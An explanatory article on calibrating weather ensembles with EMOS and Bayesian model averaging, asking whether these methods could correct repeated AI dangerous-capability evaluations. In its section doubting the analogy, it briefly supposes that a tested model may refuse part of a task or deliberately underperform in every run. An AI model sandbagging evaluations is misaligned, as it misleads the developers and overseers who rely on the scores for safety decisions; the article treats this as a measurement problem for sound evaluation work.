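# Can weather-forecast calibration correct repeated dangerous-capability evaluations? Ensemble model output statistics, Bayesian model averaging and shared bias

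## What do weather ensembles and repeated capability evaluations have in common?

An ensemble weather forecast is a set of forecasts of the same weather, made by running a computer model of the atmosphere many times with small differences in the starting data or settings. The forecasts tend to be closer to one another than to the weather that follows. Since 2005, meteorologists have had two statistical methods for correcting this, ensemble model output statistics and Bayesian model averaging. Both learn the correction from past forecasts and the weather that followed them. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) do something that looks similar. To find out whether an AI model could help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, they run it several times on the same task and get varying results. The question is whether the meteorologists' methods would work on those results.

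### Why forecasters run a model many times

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference in its state today can grow into a large one within days. Nobody can measure today's state exactly, and the models only approximate the physics. A forecast of Thursday's temperature may therefore be wrong, and a single model run doesn't show by how much. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing single forecasts in 1979 and added its first ensemble in 1992. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, its ensemble consists of 51 forecasts: a control, which starts from the best available data, and 50 others with slight changes to the starting data and the model.

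Each forecast in the set is a *member* of the ensemble. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, all 51 members share the same model structure and differ only in their initial state and in small disturbances to the physics. ECMWF also runs a machine-learning ensemble, whose members have even more in common. They all use one set of learned algorithms and, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, differ only in their starting data and in random noise injected into the model.

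*Spread* is the variance among the members. For n members x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄ it is

S² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1).

Suppose five members put tomorrow's temperature at 11, 12, 12, 13 and 17 degrees. Their mean is 13, the squared differences from it add up to 22, and S² is 22/4 = 5.5, giving a standard deviation of about 2.3 degrees. In many ensembles, the mean forecast has larger errors, on average, on days when the spread is large, so the spread helps predict the size of the error. Forecasters can learn how informative the spread is, and on what scale, only by comparing forecasts with what happened.

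They need a *verified outcome* for that, meaning the value later established as true. In weather forecasting, this is usually an instrument reading at the place and hour the forecast was for, which meteorologists call the verifying observation. The reading has errors, but it arrives on schedule and doesn't depend on the forecast model.

### Calibration, sharpness and too little spread

Forecasts are *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time and rain falls on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. *Sharpness* is the narrowness of the intervals. A calibrated forecast can still be of little use, as *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows with a simple simulation. Each day has its own mean μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and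 variance 1, and the day's outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution the outcome is drawn from. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense used here, but the first forecaster's 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the second's about 4.7. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

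They also point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. This matters for AI testing because evaluators can see from the test results alone whether they lie close together, but need outcomes to check whether an interval drawn around them is calibrated.

An ensemble is *under-dispersed* if it has too little spread, so that outcomes fall outside its range more often than they should. If five members and the outcome are exchangeable (statistically interchangeable), the outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth when all six values are sorted. The first and last ranks lie outside the members' range, so the outcome should fall inside it four times in six, or 66.7% of the time. With n members the figure is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or about 96% for 51 members.

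The *rank histogram* extends this check to all the places. For each past forecast, the forecaster finds the outcome's rank among the ordered members and plots how often each rank occurred. A calibrated ensemble gives a roughly flat histogram. An under-dispersed one gives a U shape because too many outcomes land in the two end places. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, found a U shape in a five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble whose range contained only 29% of the observed temperatures.

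They explain that forecast errors come from the starting data, the conditions at the edge of the model's region, the physics, the numerical methods and other sources, but most ensembles vary only some of these, and only partly. An error shared by every member causes no disagreement among them. The problem persists in newer models. *Xaurora* (2026) presents a machine-learned weather ensemble whose spread still had to be increased after the fact, most of all at short lead times.

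Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that a U-shaped rank histogram can also come from conditional bias, an error whose direction depends on the circumstances. Suppose every member runs three degrees too warm under clear skies and three degrees too cold under cloud. The outcome then tends to fall below the members on clear days and above them on cloudy ones, which produces the U shape. It would be best to correct the clear and cloudy days separately. A forecaster who looks only at the histogram would instead widen every ensemble, which restores calibration but makes the forecasts less sharp.

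A flat histogram can also mislead. In Hamill's example, three forecasters take turns at random. One is always half a unit too high, one is always half a unit too low, and one is too unsure, yet their pooled histogram is almost perfectly flat.

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, argue that these diagnostics leave "underdispersion" ill-defined. Exchangeability requires, at a minimum, that over many occasions the members have the same mean and variance as the truth, and that they correlate with the truth as strongly as they correlate with each other. Errors in the variance and the correlation can offset each other, so the histogram can look flat when both are wrong. It therefore seems best to use "underdispersion" only for the symptom, that outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, and to leave the cause open. The correlation condition is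 the most relevant here because it fails whenever the members resemble each other more than they resemble the truth.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do things that would raise the risk of severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. A biological test may have novices work through simulated steps towards a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. Cyber tests more often let the model work alone.

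One of the cyber tests is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

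A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task. Testers make several because language models choose their words partly at random, and in a long task an early choice can send the whole attempt down a different path. A tester who had stopped after a single run of "The Last Ones" would more likely than not have recorded a failure. Even ten runs leave room for luck. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time. (The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that had defeated the older one, so the improvement was probably real.)

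Evaluators can summarize a set of runs in more than one way. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The average matters for an attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm, while the number of scenarios with at least one success matters for an attacker who can retry unnoticed and with little effort.

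Scores also depend on *elicitation*: the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. They might give it a command line, have it break the task into parts, or keep the best of many answers. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it would be in the hands of a determined user. When the Institute measures progress over time, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and uses a simple set-up so that results stay comparable. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Because the cap applies to every run, its effect doesn't show up as scatter between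 runs.

### What hangs on the result

Several AI developers have published frameworks that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It then released the model with those protections.

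OpenAI based its judgement here on both automated benchmarks and expert assessments, not on a single score crossing a threshold. Judgements about biological risk look similar. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. A calibrated interval would quantify that uncertainty. This would be useful because underestimating dangerous capabilities could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while overestimating them would hold back a useful model unnecessarily.

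### The analogy, and two doubts about it

The proposal is to treat runs as ensemble members and the model's true capability as the weather. Testers would collect past evaluations in which the true capability later became known, estimate how far and in which direction the runs tend to miss, and shift the next result and widen its uncertainty range to match.

A little notation makes it possible to test this. Let y be the *target* for a task, the quantity testers actually want to know, such as the success rate that a skilled attacker would reach with the model's help. Then

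score of a run = y + β + u + run noise.

The *run noise* differs from run to run and has variance σ². The other two terms are the *shared bias*, the error common to all runs on a task. Its constant part β is the same for every task, and its varying part u changes from task to task, with mean zero and variance τ². (Scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100% fit a simple sum imperfectly, but the sum will do to set out the problem.)

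In an invented case, the target on some task is 80%. Tight token limits lower scores by 10 points on every task, and a missing tool lowers this one by another 5, so β = −10 and u = −5. The runs will scatter around 65%. Averaging n of them cuts the variance of the noise to σ²/n. With a thousand runs, the average would have a tiny margin of error but would still be very near 65%, about 15 points below the target.

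The first reason to doubt the analogy is that runs of one model err together. They share the model's training, and usually the prompts, tools, budget and grading. If the model refuses part of a task or deliberately underperforms, it may do so in every run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying the prompts between runs. Unlike plain repetition, this turns a little of the shared error into visible variation in the results, much as a weather service does when it varies the starting data.

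Shared error can be corrected when there are outcomes to check against. Forecasters routinely correct biases in weather models because they can measure y within days and compare it with thousands of past forecasts. The more serious doubt is that few capability results are ever verified. Nobody will allow a real attack to check a forecast, and the substitutes, such as a later test with much stronger elicitation or a controlled trial with human participants, are expensive and themselves uncertain. Without some values of y, testers can estimate σ² from the runs they have, but they can't estimate β or τ² from those runs.

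## How does EMOS correct a forecast ensemble?

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) turns the members of an ensemble into one normal distribution, or bell curve. A regression on past forecasts and their verified outcomes sets the curve's centre and width. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) proposed the method in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* to fix a weakness in the regressions that forecasters already used. An ordinary regression corrects a forecast and gives it a margin of error, but the margin is the same every day because it reflects the typical size of past errors. EMOS lets the margin grow and shrink with the ensemble's spread, which helps indicate how far to trust that day's forecast.

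### The formula and its coefficients

For members X₁, …, Xₘ with spread S², the EMOS forecast of the outcome y is

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²),

where N(μ, σ²) stands for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

The coefficients a and b₁, …, bₘ set the mean. If all the members run two degrees too warm, a is two degrees lower to compensate. The weights b₁, …, bₘ give more informative members more influence. They can also correct an error that grows with the forecast, as when a model predicts hot days too hot and cold days too cold.

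The coefficients c and d, neither of which may be negative, set the variance. EMOS multiplies the spread among the members by d and adds c, the variance that remains even when all the members agree. So c has to cover shared errors that vary from day to day, which neither a nor the spread can capture.

This general form suits an ensemble whose members are distinguishable, such as one that pools the models of several weather centres. The 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's ensemble are exchangeable. Member 7 today has no particular connection to member 7 yesterday, so there is no reason to give it a separate weight. For exchangeable members, the regression uses only their mean x̄, and the forecast becomes N(a + bx̄, c + dS²), which has four coefficients regardless of the number of members. Repeated runs of one AI model on one task are also exchangeable, so this version applies to them.

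The five temperatures in the earlier example have a mean of 13 degrees and S² of 5.5. If past forecasts gave a = −1, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 1, the corrected forecast would have a mean of 12 degrees, a variance of 8.5 and a 90% interval from 7.2 to 16.8 degrees. If all five members had forecast 13 degrees, the raw ensemble would have shown no uncertainty, but EMOS would still have given a variance of 3 and a 90% interval from 9.2 to 14.8 degrees.

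### Choosing the coefficients with the CRPS

To fit the coefficients, a forecaster needs a way to grade a whole distribution against the single value that occurred. Gneiting and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be t or lower. Once the outcome y is known, the ideal F would have been a step, 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast and that step:

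CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}]² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score comes in the units of the forecast, such as degrees. For a bare point forecast with no stated uncertainty, it reduces to the absolute error.

For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form. Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the error measured in forecast standard deviations, and write Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. Then

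CRPS = σ { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }.

Suppose the forecast mean is 12 degrees and the actual temperature is 14. With a standard deviation of 2, the CRPS is 1.20. An overconfident forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 1.72, and a vague one with a standard deviation of 8 would score 2.07. The CRPS is also a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe.

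The textbook alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. This minimises a different score, the negative logarithm of the forecast density at y. For a normal distribution that score is ½ ln(2πσ²) + z²/2, and Gneiting and colleagues are concerned about the squared term. When z goes from 2 to 6, the error term of the logarithmic score rises from 2 to 18, while the CRPS rises from 1.45σ to 5.44σ. A few days with extreme errors in the training set can therefore dominate a likelihood fit, which tends to widen all the intervals.

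In their data this happened mainly with temperature. Intervals meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7% after a likelihood fit and 68.6% after a CRPS fit, and the CRPS intervals were 8% narrower. For pressure the two fits were close, at 68.1% and 65.9%, so the practical advantage is modest. The CRPS fit did very slightly better on new data even by the logarithmic score, which the likelihood fit minimised in training.

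No formula gives the best coefficients directly, so a computer searches for them numerically. Depending on where it starts, the search may settle on coefficients that are not the best. Minimising the CRPS can also take a lot of computing, as it does for the model in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015), which combines two types of distribution. The paper therefore also tries maximum likelihood.

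### The 2005 test

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from a University of Washington ensemble. Its five members all used the same regional weather model, but each took its starting data and boundary conditions from a different source. Three sources were from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one from the Canadian weather service and one from the US Navy. The data covered 102 days between January and June 2000 and included 16,015 pressure observations and 56,489 temperature observations.

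They refitted the coefficients for each new forecast, using a sliding window of the 40 most recent days that had both forecasts and outcomes. They had tried windows from 19 to 62 days. Windows under 30 days gave intervals that were too narrow, and beyond 45 days the scores slowly worsened, presumably because the model's biases change with the seasons. The test covered 39 days between late April and the end of June.

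They compared the five members' range, which should contain 66.7% of outcomes, with the central 66.7% interval of each corrected forecast. Widths and scores below are in millibars for pressure and degrees for temperature. "Climatology" is a normal distribution fitted only to the recent observations. They left it out for temperature, where it was even less competitive than for pressure.

| Forecast | Pressure: coverage | Width | CRPS | Temperature: coverage | Width | CRPS |
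|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Each member bias-corrected | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 |
| Climatology | 67.0% | 11.83 | 3.32 | – | – | – |

EMOS brought both coverages close to the target, though for temperature this required doubling the width of the intervals. Climatology also had the right coverage for pressure, but its intervals were two and a half times as wide as those of EMOS.

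In the second row, correcting each member's bias separately made the pressure ensemble more under-dispersed, and coverage fell from 53.9% to 40.7%. Some of the raw spread came from differences in the members' biases. Removing those biases pulled the members together but left the errors they shared. Correcting bias therefore can't replace correcting the spread, and it can make overconfidence worse.

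EMOS also improved the central forecast. The typical (root-mean-square) error in pressure was 2.73 millibars for the raw ensemble mean, 2.69 after bias correction and 2.48 with EMOS, which also gives the members different weights. When Gneiting and colleagues forced all five weights to be equal, as an exchangeable ensemble would require, scores got up to 7% worse. An exchangeable ensemble would lose nothing from equal weights, because its members have no systematic differences.

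The test covered only 39 days in one spring, which is a small sample. It included thousands of observations, but pressure errors at neighbouring stations on the same day are much alike, so the effective sample is smaller than that number. The 40-day window was also chosen using the same test days. This probably inflated the pressure results only a little, since any window between 30 and 45 days scored about the same.

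### Hope Airport: a forecast that ignored the spread

On 25 May 2000 the five ensemble members gave pressures for Hope Airport in British Columbia ranging from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, a gap of 13.1. Although EMOS corrects for under-dispersion, its interval was narrower than this range, running from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, a width of 4.6. The observed pressure was about 1008 millibars, inside the EMOS interval.

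The reason is that the fit for that day gave variance coefficients of c = 5.74 and d = 0.00. The forecast variance was therefore 5.74 however much the members differed, and the standard deviation was √5.74 ≈ 2.4 millibars. A central 66.7% interval extends 0.967 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives 1009.6 ± 2.3 millibars. The five members had a range of 13.1 millibars, so their variance was at least 21. With d = 1 and the same c, the interval would have been more than 10 millibars wide.

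A d of zero means that the spread did not help predict the size of the error over the training days. The correlation between the spread and the squared error of the ensemble mean was only 0.11 in that 40-day window. With d at zero, the forecast's variance was c alone, so its margin of error was constant, as in the ordinary regression.

Over the whole period from January to June, the correlation between the ensemble's spread and the squared error was 0.33. This is stronger than it looks, because the squared error on a single occasion is one random draw and a poor measure of how uncertain the forecast was. Even if the spread gave the exact variance of a normally distributed error every time, the correlation could not exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58. Averaging over all the stations on each day removes some of this noise, and raised the correlation to 0.52. The spread of this ensemble carried information,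 but 40 days were sometimes too few to detect it.

EMOS can produce calibrated intervals even when disagreement among members is uninformative, but it needs the record of past errors, because nothing else determines c. In the Washington test, the EMOS interval was shorter than the ensemble's range in 28% of the pressure forecasts, and inspecting the members alone would not have shown which ones.

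### Near-duplicate members and EMOS+

The weights for the same day look odd. The member that started from NCEP's global analysis got 0.38, the Canadian one 0.36 and the Navy one 0.29. The two that started from NCEP's regional analyses got −0.16 and 0.01. Taken literally, the −0.16 means that if this member predicts higher pressure and the others don't change, the corrected forecast should be lower.

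This results from the similarity of the three members with NCEP starting data, not from anything in the atmosphere. Their correlations were between 0.93 and 0.97 over the training period. If two members almost always agree, weights of 0.2 and 0.2 fit the past about as well as 0.6 and −0.2, and a handful of unusual days can determine which pair fits best. The training data therefore determine the group's total weight fairly well, but not how that weight is divided among its members.

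Gneiting and colleagues therefore offer EMOS+, a variant with no negative weights. It fits the ordinary model, sets any negative weight to zero, recalculates S² from the remaining members, and repeats the fit until no negative weights are left. For 25 May, the first round removed the member with a weight of −0.16. Refitting gave the other regional NCEP member a weight of −0.09, so it was removed too. The final weights were 0.31, 0.31 and 0.25 on three members, one from each weather centre.

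EMOS+ and EMOS forecasts had the same CRPS, 1.39 for pressure and 1.61 for temperature. For pressure, an ensemble of only the three members that EMOS+ kept did equally well. The other two, one of which the university dropped from its ensemble that August, had added almost no new information. A less accurate member can likewise be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors differ from those of the other members.

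Gneiting and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate members can also mask the relation between spread and error. With plain EMOS, d was negligible for pressure on most of the 39 test days, while with EMOS+ it was mostly above zero, although it stayed at zero for 25 May. If they are right, a small d partly reflects how the ensemble was put together, and a better-chosen set of members might have a more informative spread.

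### Post-processing today

Meteorologists call any statistical correction that follows the model run *post-processing*. In a large trial at ECMWF that helped establish EMOS, Richardson and colleagues (2015, *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*) tested several methods on forecasts from 2002 to 2014 and found that EMOS worked best for temperature, rain, wind and cloud. At European stations, a corrected temperature forecast for six days ahead was about as good as a raw one for four days ahead. They estimated that the overall gain was equal to 10 to 20 years of model development. The percentage gain from correcting temperature forecasts hardly changed over the period, even though the model itself improved a great deal.

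A long training set includes forecasts from older versions of the model, whose errors may differ from those of the current one. To avoid this problem, ECMWF produces *reforecasts* by running the current model on dates from the past 20 years, for which the weather is already known. Corrections trained on reforecasts worked as well as those trained on a sliding window, even though each reforecast at the time had only five members, too few to estimate the spread well.

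EMOS is still in use. The UK Met Office runs a post-processing system called IMPROVER, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that several weather services use EMOS operationally. Where a normal distribution fits badly, EMOS can use another, such as one cut off at zero for wind speed. Neural networks often do better than EMOS when there are enough data to train them.

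The bigger change is that weather models that learn from data now run alongside the physics-based ones. Some are trained to minimise the CRPS, the score that Gneiting and colleagues used to fit their corrections. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble this way, as *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains. One might expect such a model to produce calibrated forecasts that need no further correction.

Ensemble forecasts often need correction at weather stations. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 stations in the second half of 2025. Both ensembles were strongly under-dispersed and had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from only the station's 50 most recent wind readings. After EMOS correction, both beat this baseline up to 11 days ahead and performed almost equally well, though some under-dispersion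 remained. For temperature at British sites, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, found that EMOS helped the AI ensemble about as much as it helped a physics-based one.

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, checked three leading models, two AI-based and one hybrid. In most cases, the models' intervals contained the outcome less often than they should have, especially in extreme weather. They point out that larger ensembles would not fix this, since all the members share the model's structural errors. EMOS generally helped, but an alternative called online conformal prediction came closer to the stated coverage. For a 90% interval, this method widens the next interval by nine small steps after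 each miss and narrows it by one step after each hit, so the changes balance when one outcome in ten falls outside. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it requires a steady supply of outcomes.

The best opposing evidence comes from Wessel and colleagues, who found that two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, produced well-calibrated global temperature forecasts for 2022 without any correction. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was not well calibrated. Its *spread-skill ratio*, the typical spread divided by the typical error of the ensemble mean, was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short range, when it should be close to 1. At three days ahead, EMOS improved that ensemble's CRPS by 14%, while the raw forecasts from GenCast and WeatherNext 2 were 17% and 25% better than the uncorrected ensemble.

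Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counted as the truth, since a model can be calibrated for the target it was trained on but overconfident about the one its users care about. Wessel and colleagues checked most of their forecasts against an *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the weather that combines observations with a model, and the AI models had been trained on the same kind of analysis. Against station readings, the AI models kept their lead but looked less impressive. About half of the record temperatures at stations lay above every ensemble member, compared with roughly 10–20% on the grid. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar contrast for another AI ensemble, whose rank histogram was nearly flat on the grid and mildly U-shaped at stations.

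Wessel and colleagues also found that EMOS overestimated the chance of record heat three days ahead. Record heat occurred 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble implied, but 28% less often than the EMOS forecasts implied, because the bell curve put too much probability on extreme temperatures. EMOS corrected forecasts of ordinary temperatures well but overcorrected forecasts of rare ones, for which there are few past cases to learn from.

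Some developers now build the correction into the model. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained partly on station readings. At stations held out of training, it cut the CRPS for temperature by up to 30% relative to WeatherNext 2. Training on observations can still leave the ensemble with too little spread, because the model learns the spread from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. The developers therefore switch off random parts of the network, differently for each member, to push the forecasts further apart. Even so, its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size were more under-dispersed than those of WeatherNext 2.

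## How does Bayesian model averaging do it differently?

EMOS fits one bell curve to the whole ensemble. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts a separate bell curve around each member and adds the curves together, giving more weight to members that have done well in the past. Statisticians already used BMA to combine rival statistical models when they couldn't tell which was right, and Raftery and colleagues adapted it to weather ensembles in 2005. They assume that one member of each ensemble is the best forecast but that nobody knows in advance which one. In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010) point out that working forecasters often reason similarly, picking one or a few forecasts that have been accurate lately and setting the others aside.

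### One curve for each member

BMA first corrects each member's bias. A linear regression of past outcomes on member k's past forecasts gives two coefficients, aₖ and bₖ, which turn the raw forecast Xₖ into a corrected one, fₖ = aₖ + bₖXₖ. The forecast density for the outcome y is then

p(y) = w₁g(y; f₁, h²) + … + wₘg(y; fₘ, h²),

where g(y; f, h²) is the height at y of a normal curve with mean f and variance h². The weight wₖ is the probability that member k is the best forecast, estimated from the training set. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The width h is the same for every member and describes how far outcomes tend to fall from the best member's corrected forecast.

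On 12 June 2000, the University of Washington's five-member ensemble forecast the temperature at Packwood, Washington, two days later. Three members predicted around 291 K (18 °C) and two around 284 K (11 °C). The actual temperature was 292.6 K, higher than all five forecasts.

| Source of starting data | Forecast (K) | Corrected forecast (K) | Weight | Probability of being best, given the outcome |
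|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEP, global | 284.5 | 285.2 | 0.38 | 1% |
| NCEP, regional (Eta) | 290.6 | 291.2 | 0.27 | 51% |
| NCEP, regional (NGM) | 291.7 | 292.4 | 0.03 | 7% |
| Canadian weather service | 290.0 | 290.8 | 0.24 | 41% |
| US Navy | 283.9 | 285.5 | 0.08 | under 1% |

The BMA distribution for that day had two peaks, one near each group of members. Its weighted mean was 288.4 K, a temperature that no member had forecast, so a single number would have summarised the distribution badly. The outcome fell inside the 90% interval. Raftery and colleagues don't state h for that day, but a value of 2.5 degrees is consistent with two peaks and would give an interval from about 282 to 294 K. The last column of the table also assumes 2.5 degrees. EMOS can't produce a two-peaked forecast, but most of the BMA distributions in the Washington data had only one peak.

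The BMA weights reflect each member's overlap with the others as well as its accuracy. The NGM member had the third-smallest errors in the training period but a weight of only 0.03. It was nearly a duplicate of the other two NCEP members, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. The more distinctive Navy member received a weight of 0.08 despite having the largest errors. BMA gives near-duplicates weights near zero, whereas EMOS may give them negative weights.

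### Fitting the weights and the width

The weights and the width are harder to estimate than the regression coefficients because the training set doesn't record which member was best on each occasion. Raftery and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method for this kind of missing information. It starts from a guess at the weights and h, then alternates between two steps.

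The expectation step takes each past case i and works out the probability that member k was the best, given the outcome yᵢ and the current guesses:

zₖᵢ = wₖ g(yᵢ; fₖᵢ, h²) / Σⱼ wⱼ g(yᵢ; fⱼᵢ, h²).

The last column of the Packwood table shows the result of this calculation. The NGM member was closest to the outcome but gets only 7% because its prior weight was so low. The Eta member was a little further away and gets 51%.

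The maximisation step then updates the guesses. With T past cases, the new weight of each member is its average probability of having been best, and the new h² is an average of the squared errors in which each member counts in proportion to that probability:

wₖ = (1/T) Σᵢ zₖᵢ  and  h² = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₖ zₖᵢ (yᵢ − fₖᵢ)².

The two steps repeat until the estimates hardly change. Each round improves the fit to the training data, though the result can depend on the starting guess, as with EMOS. Finally, Raftery and colleagues hold everything else fixed, try a range of values for h around the EM estimate, and keep the one with the lowest CRPS on the training data.

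### Why spread can track error and still be too small

Ensemble spread often helps predict the size of the error even though it is too small, which looks contradictory at first. The variance of the BMA distribution shows how both can be true. Drawing a value from the distribution amounts to picking a member at random, with probabilities w₁, …, wₘ, and then drawing y from the curve around that member. The mean is μ = Σ wₖfₖ. The average of y² is Σ wₖ(fₖ² + h²), and subtracting μ² from it leaves

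variance of y = Σ wₖ(fₖ − μ)² + h².

The sum is the variance between the corrected members, and h² is the variance of the outcome around the best member. When the members disagree more, the total variance grows and large errors become more likely. The total is always larger than the variance between members by h², so an interval based on the members alone will be too narrow. At Packwood the variance between members was 8.5. With h at 2.5 degrees, the total would have been 14.8, and if all five corrected forecasts had agreed, it would still have been 6.25.

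In the Washington temperature forecasts, the ensemble's range contained too few outcomes, but it had a weak positive correlation (0.18) with the ensemble's error when both were averaged over each day. The decomposition holds for the BMA distribution by construction, so it explains a real ensemble only to the extent that the distribution describes that ensemble well. Like c in EMOS, h² doesn't show where the remaining error comes from.

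### How well the intervals did

The 90% intervals for temperature contained 90.0% of the outcomes. They were 9.6 degrees wide on average, about a third of the width of intervals based only on the long-run distribution of temperatures. The exact match slightly overstates how well calibrated the method is, because Raftery and colleagues compared training windows of 10 to 60 days on the same test data. Coverage rose with the length of the window and reached 90.0% at the 25 days they chose. The pressure intervals, also with a 25-day window, contained 90.4% of the outcomes. The CRPS for temperature was 1.62, almost the same as EMOS's 1.61 over the same test period.

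They also tested BMA on simulated ensembles whose faults, if any, were known. In one simulation, the members and the outcome came from the same distribution, so the ensemble needed no correction. BMA made these forecasts slightly too wide. Its 90% intervals contained 91.7% of outcomes, and its 66.7% intervals contained 71.7%. In another simulation, the ensemble was over-dispersed, and the members' range contained 91.3% of outcomes when it should have contained 66.7%. BMA removed most of the excess, but its 66.7% intervals still contained 72.0% of outcomes.

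In three more simulations, the members were unrelated to the outcome. The regression slopes fell to about zero, so every corrected forecast was nearly the same constant, and BMA defaulted to the long-run distribution. Its 90% intervals contained 90.0% or 90.1% of outcomes. This is reassuring because a correction method should give wide intervals when its inputs are worthless.

The slight excess width in the other cases fits a general result. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average of different forecast distributions is over-dispersed if each of them has the right dispersion. Averaging therefore helps when the individual distributions are too narrow. BMA can compensate for excess width by making h small, but h² can't go below zero, so no choice of h will remove the excess if the corrected members are already further apart than the real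 uncertainty warrants.

### When the members are interchangeable

The weights caused problems in larger ensembles. *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System* (Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues, 2007) applied BMA to 16 members, fitting it separately at each of 21 stations. As many as three-quarters of the weights were small. The most heavily weighted members could also change sharply from one day to the next, although only one day in the 40-day training window had changed.

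Hamill (2006), in *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts”*, suspected overfitting, in which a method fits chance patterns in a small training set. He tested this on 14 members that differed only in their random perturbations, so their true weights had to be equal. With 40 days of training data, fitting the weights reduced skill from 0.38 with equal weights to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the skill of the long-run distribution and 1 is a perfect forecast. With 22 years of data, fitted and equal weights both scored 0.41.

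Fraley and colleagues changed the method so that all members of an exchangeable group share one weight, one a and one b, and the maximisation step averages the probabilities zₖᵢ over the group. On a Washington ensemble of 80 interchangeable members, the CRPS for temperature one day ahead fell from 2.84 to 1.76. Adding eight distinguishable members, which took their starting data from different global models, lowered the CRPS to 1.48, compared with 1.55 for the eight alone. When they fitted a separate weight for each of the 80 members, those weights fluctuated randomly, but their total hardly changed and the CRPS stayed at 1.48.

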